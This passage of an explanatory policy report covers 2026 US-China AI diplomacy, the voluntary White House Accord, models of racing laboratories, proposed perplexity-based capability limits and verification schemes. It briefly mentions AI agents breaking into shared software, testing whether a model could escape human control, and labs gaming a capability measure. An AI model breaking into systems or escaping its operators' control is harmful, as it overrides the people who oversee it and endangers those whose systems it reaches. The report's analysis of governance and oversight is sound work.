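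In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe the two governments as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, each afraid that slowing down would help the other. They recommend cooperating on a narrower problem, containing incidents in which an AI agent breaks into shared software. Such an incident could cause damage across many countries, so both governments have an interest in containing it even if neither trusts the other or slows down. A deal like this would reduce the harm from each incident but would not slow the race.

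### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month and said on 24 September that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had written on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interprets as continued opposition to guardrails.

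The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. The White House named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that they discussed limits on systems far more capable than people.

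None of these steps limited how fast either country could develop AI or what it could build. The incident channel resembles the hotline of 1963. It could help if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese system during a test and Chinese officials had to decide whether the break-in was an attack.

A channel for governments to report AI accidents to each other works only if they use it honestly. A government that reports an accident also reveals something about what its AI can do, and in Ding's model of competing laboratories, that kind of warning can make a rival speed up. Each government could therefore be tempted to report only the incidents that the other would discover anyway.

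The summer's break-ins may not have caused the agreement. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), published on 3 July, mentions that Bessent announced plans in May for a US-Chinese protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. It also finds that several governments increasingly share four worries: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. The two countries were therefore already moving toward talks, though the incidents may have made it easier to argue for a channel.

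### The White House Accord

Three days after the summit ended, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. In the one-page text, each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
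2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It does not limit the speed of development or require the companies to publish the audits, and it leaves open whether the steps should later become law. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

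Gan argues that the Accord leaves the incentive to race intact. Each laboratory can still choose how much computing power to put into stronger models and still gains as much from arriving first. Audits could make laboratories do more safety work, so Gan calculates what happens if every laboratory raises the share of computing power it uses for safety.

| Share for safety | Share that racing labs put into stronger models | Chance of catastrophe in the race | Chance under a common rule |
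|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

The racing laboratories use part of the added safety to go faster, which is risk compensation again. In the last row, they put everything that is left into stronger models and nothing into serving customers, which they can do because customers bring in no money in the model. A real company that needed the revenue would speed up less, so audits might help more than they do in the table.

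A voluntary promise to go slower would not hold in the model either, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. If one laboratory kept to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as when the rule covers all three.

In Gan's model, the number of laboratories affects whether the others slow down when one slows slightly. With N equally placed laboratories, the others slow only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory keeps whether it wins or loses. That threshold is three times for three laboratories and zero for two. When there are only two, a small slowdown by one therefore always leads the other to slow somewhat, because the rival is now more likely to win and so has more to lose from a catastrophe and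 less to gain from a further lead. If two states behaved like this, unilateral restraint would be less hopeless than Bessent assumes, but Gan's prize is commercial leadership, and a state might value military dominance differently.

Gan finds one other arrangement that would slow the laboratories to the pace set by the common rule. If every laboratory published its findings on capability immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out. Foreign competitors could also read the findings, so an American government that wanted to keep its lead over China would be unlikely to allow immediate publication.

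There is still a reasonable case for audits as a first step. Even in Gan's pessimistic example, a large increase in safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points without Beijing's consent. Gan's model also does not measure how well monitoring works, and an auditor who finds that an AI system behaves dangerously may prevent an accident however fast the race is moving. Audits would also help with a later limit on speed, since checking whether a company had kept to the limit would require knowing what it was building.

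The case is weaker if companies can choose lenient auditors, or if politicians treat the Accord as a substitute for law. It also depends on who can see the results. Earlier in September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a coalition of advocacy groups, objected that the government's process for reviewing new models before release was confidential and asked Trump to publish the framework for it. If Americans outside the government cannot tell whether companies are complying, Chinese officials will have even less reason to believe that they are.

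### The November summit and safety steps in China

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI there, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's official account had one line on AI, about improving communication, preventing security risks and keeping the technology under human control. Trump told reporters they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

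Bessent described an understanding on military AI in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second version would allow autonomy in smaller actions, and someone would have to decide which actions are major. Both versions go beyond the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding would also be hard to check, because a country could have a human approve whatever the system recommends.

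The United States and China kept competing over chips while they held talks on safety. In the same weeks, the United States placed new restrictions on China's use of advanced chips, which analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected to strain relations.

Chinese companies took more concrete steps than either government. Thorbecke, a columnist on Asian technology for Bloomberg, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 percent of them. In the following weeks:

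- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside evaluations of its most serious risks.
- DeepSeek paid a third party to test whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added guardrails to its new flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

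Moonshot gave up some capability and Zhipu some time. Alibaba may have had commercial reasons for keeping its best model to itself. The other two companies added checks. Chinese officials announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. A policy framework issued in September added the loss of human control to its list of risks.

Thorbecke attributes the change partly to the debate abroad and partly to pressure at home, where the Communist Party has its own reasons to dislike machines that nobody controls. She thinks the change weakens the American argument that competition with China prevents the United States from slowing down. It weakens the claim that Chinese developers ignore safety, but it doesn't refute Bessent's narrower claim that China won't pause, since none of these companies paused.

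### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Unlike the Accord, the proposal would restrict capability directly. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory could pass one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

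A limit needs a measure, and the suggested one, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, then over n words

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum. Perplexity is useful because it changes smoothly and anyone with access to a model can calculate it.

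Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but criticised the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A laboratory that had reached the floor could stop improving its model's predictions and use reinforcement learning to make it a better hacker or researcher, so the danger would keep growing even though the laboratory complied with the limit.

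An agreed numerical limit could help, as a known threshold did in the climate experiments. But players lost money when they crossed that threshold, whereas a laboratory that crosses an agreed limit might lose nothing unless somebody imposes a penalty. An agreement also can't change the point at which AI becomes dangerous, so if the limit is too loose, laboratories may pass that point while still feeling safe.

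The proposal is addressed to laboratories. If only American laboratories accepted it, the US government would face the problem Bessent raised, and might press them to abandon it as soon as a Chinese model came close to matching theirs.

### The Manchester Compact

Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the announcement by the Prime Minister's Office, lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

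Unlike most of the year's other proposals, the Compact is aimed at states. It has no text yet, and G20 declarations are not legally binding. Trump had rejected global regulation less than two weeks earlier, so he may accept only general principles. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain would be asking other states for commitments it has not yet imposed on its own developers.

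Disclosure of incidents may be the easiest part to achieve. In 2026 the world learned of most break-ins because companies chose to report them. If all companies had to report them, none would put itself at a disadvantage by doing so. Independent checks would be harder, because states would have to let outsiders examine systems they consider vital to their security.

### Whom the commitments bind, and who could check

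| Commitment | Whom it covers | Could an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's partial pause | One company | Only with access to its records |
| US-China incident channel and dialogue | Both governments, which promise to talk | Meetings yes, honest reporting hardly |
| White House Accord | Six American companies, voluntarily | The auditors could, but need not publish |
| Understanding on military AI | Both governments, with no agreed text | No method announced |
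| Capability limits | Laboratories that agree to them | Partly, if inspectors can test every model |
| Manchester Compact | States that agree to it | Depends on the independent checks |

The only commitments that would slow AI development applied to companies, and those that covered both states were the least demanding. The American government tightened some safeguards after the warnings but refused to slow down, citing China as the reason. China's government called for cooperation but did not offer to slow down either. By early December, the warnings had led some companies to hold back a little, but neither state had accepted a limit on how far or how fast it would develop AI.

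Countries in a race can fail to slow down even if their officials take the warnings seriously. In RAND's game, a country that is certain its rival will accelerate won't slow down at any level of danger. The incidents raised estimates of the danger but did not show either government what the other would do.

IFP therefore wants the United States to develop ways of verifying restraint before it decides whether restraint is needed. It recommends a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, sites for testing the hardware, and a data centre designed to let outsiders check everything that happens inside. American and Chinese officials would use their dialogue to draw up joint guidelines and prepare for verification. This preparation would be worthwhile even if the dangers turned out to be small, and starting early matters if, as Gan calculates, growing computing power leaves less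 time to respond to cheating.

The same report recommends stricter chip controls to extend the American lead and give the country more time and leverage. Chinese officials might see this as they saw Amodei's proposal, as a plan to stay ahead with an offer to talk about safety. As a partial answer to mistrust, IFP wants intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor foreign computing power without other governments' cooperation, much as satellites helped the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile launchers. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a stronger model, and a limit on the pace of AI would depend on knowing which.
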